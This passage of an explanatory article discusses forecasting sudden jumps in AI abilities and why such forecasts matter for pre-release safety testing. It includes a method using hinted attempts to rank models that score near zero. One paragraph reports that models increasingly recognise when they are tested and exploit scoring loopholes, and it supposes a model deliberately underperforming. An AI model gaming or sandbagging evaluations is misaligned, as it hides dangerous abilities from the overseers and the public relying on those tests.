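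Other discrepancies are harder to explain. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the original experiments but followed a clean trend in the second set, which differed in the number of answer options and other details. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, which of the two training collections looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text or on computer code. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a trend from someone else's experiment will apply to a new model.

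### Testing models before release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers disagree about how unpredictable jumps are and cannot yet tell whether new forecasting methods will help. The report, written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, came out in February, nine months before the results with hints. Those results give good reason for more optimism about predicting jumps on exam-style questions with worked solutions, but they don't establish whether jumps in other abilities can be predicted.

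People may disagree partly because they are answering different questions. The next score is reasonably predictable when scores have risen smoothly through several models, but not when they have all been zero. Forecasts based on size or compute also leave out jumps that come from new ways of using the models. In Bengio and colleagues' example, models became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step.

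Predicting jumps matters for safety because companies often test for dangerous abilities shortly before they release a model. If they could forecast a jump, they could prepare the right tests and safeguards while the model was still in training. Without a forecast, they have to test each new model for a wide range of abilities, including ones its predecessor lacked. A score near zero is also hard to interpret, because the model might be far from the threshold or just short of it. If it is just short, a user could bring out the ability with a little fine-tuning after release.

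The tests are becoming less reliable. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often recognise when they are being tested, and they exploit loopholes in the scoring, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Forecasts have the same weakness because researchers fit them to test scores. If a model deliberately did badly on a test, a forecast based on its score would make its successors look safer too.

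Hints might help testers distinguish between models that all score near zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that one hinted attempt per problem ranked seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME problems about as accurately as five ordinary attempts. Needing fewer attempts would save money in safety testing, where a single run of one cyberattack test costs about $3,000 to $5,000, but the team has not yet tried hints on such tests.
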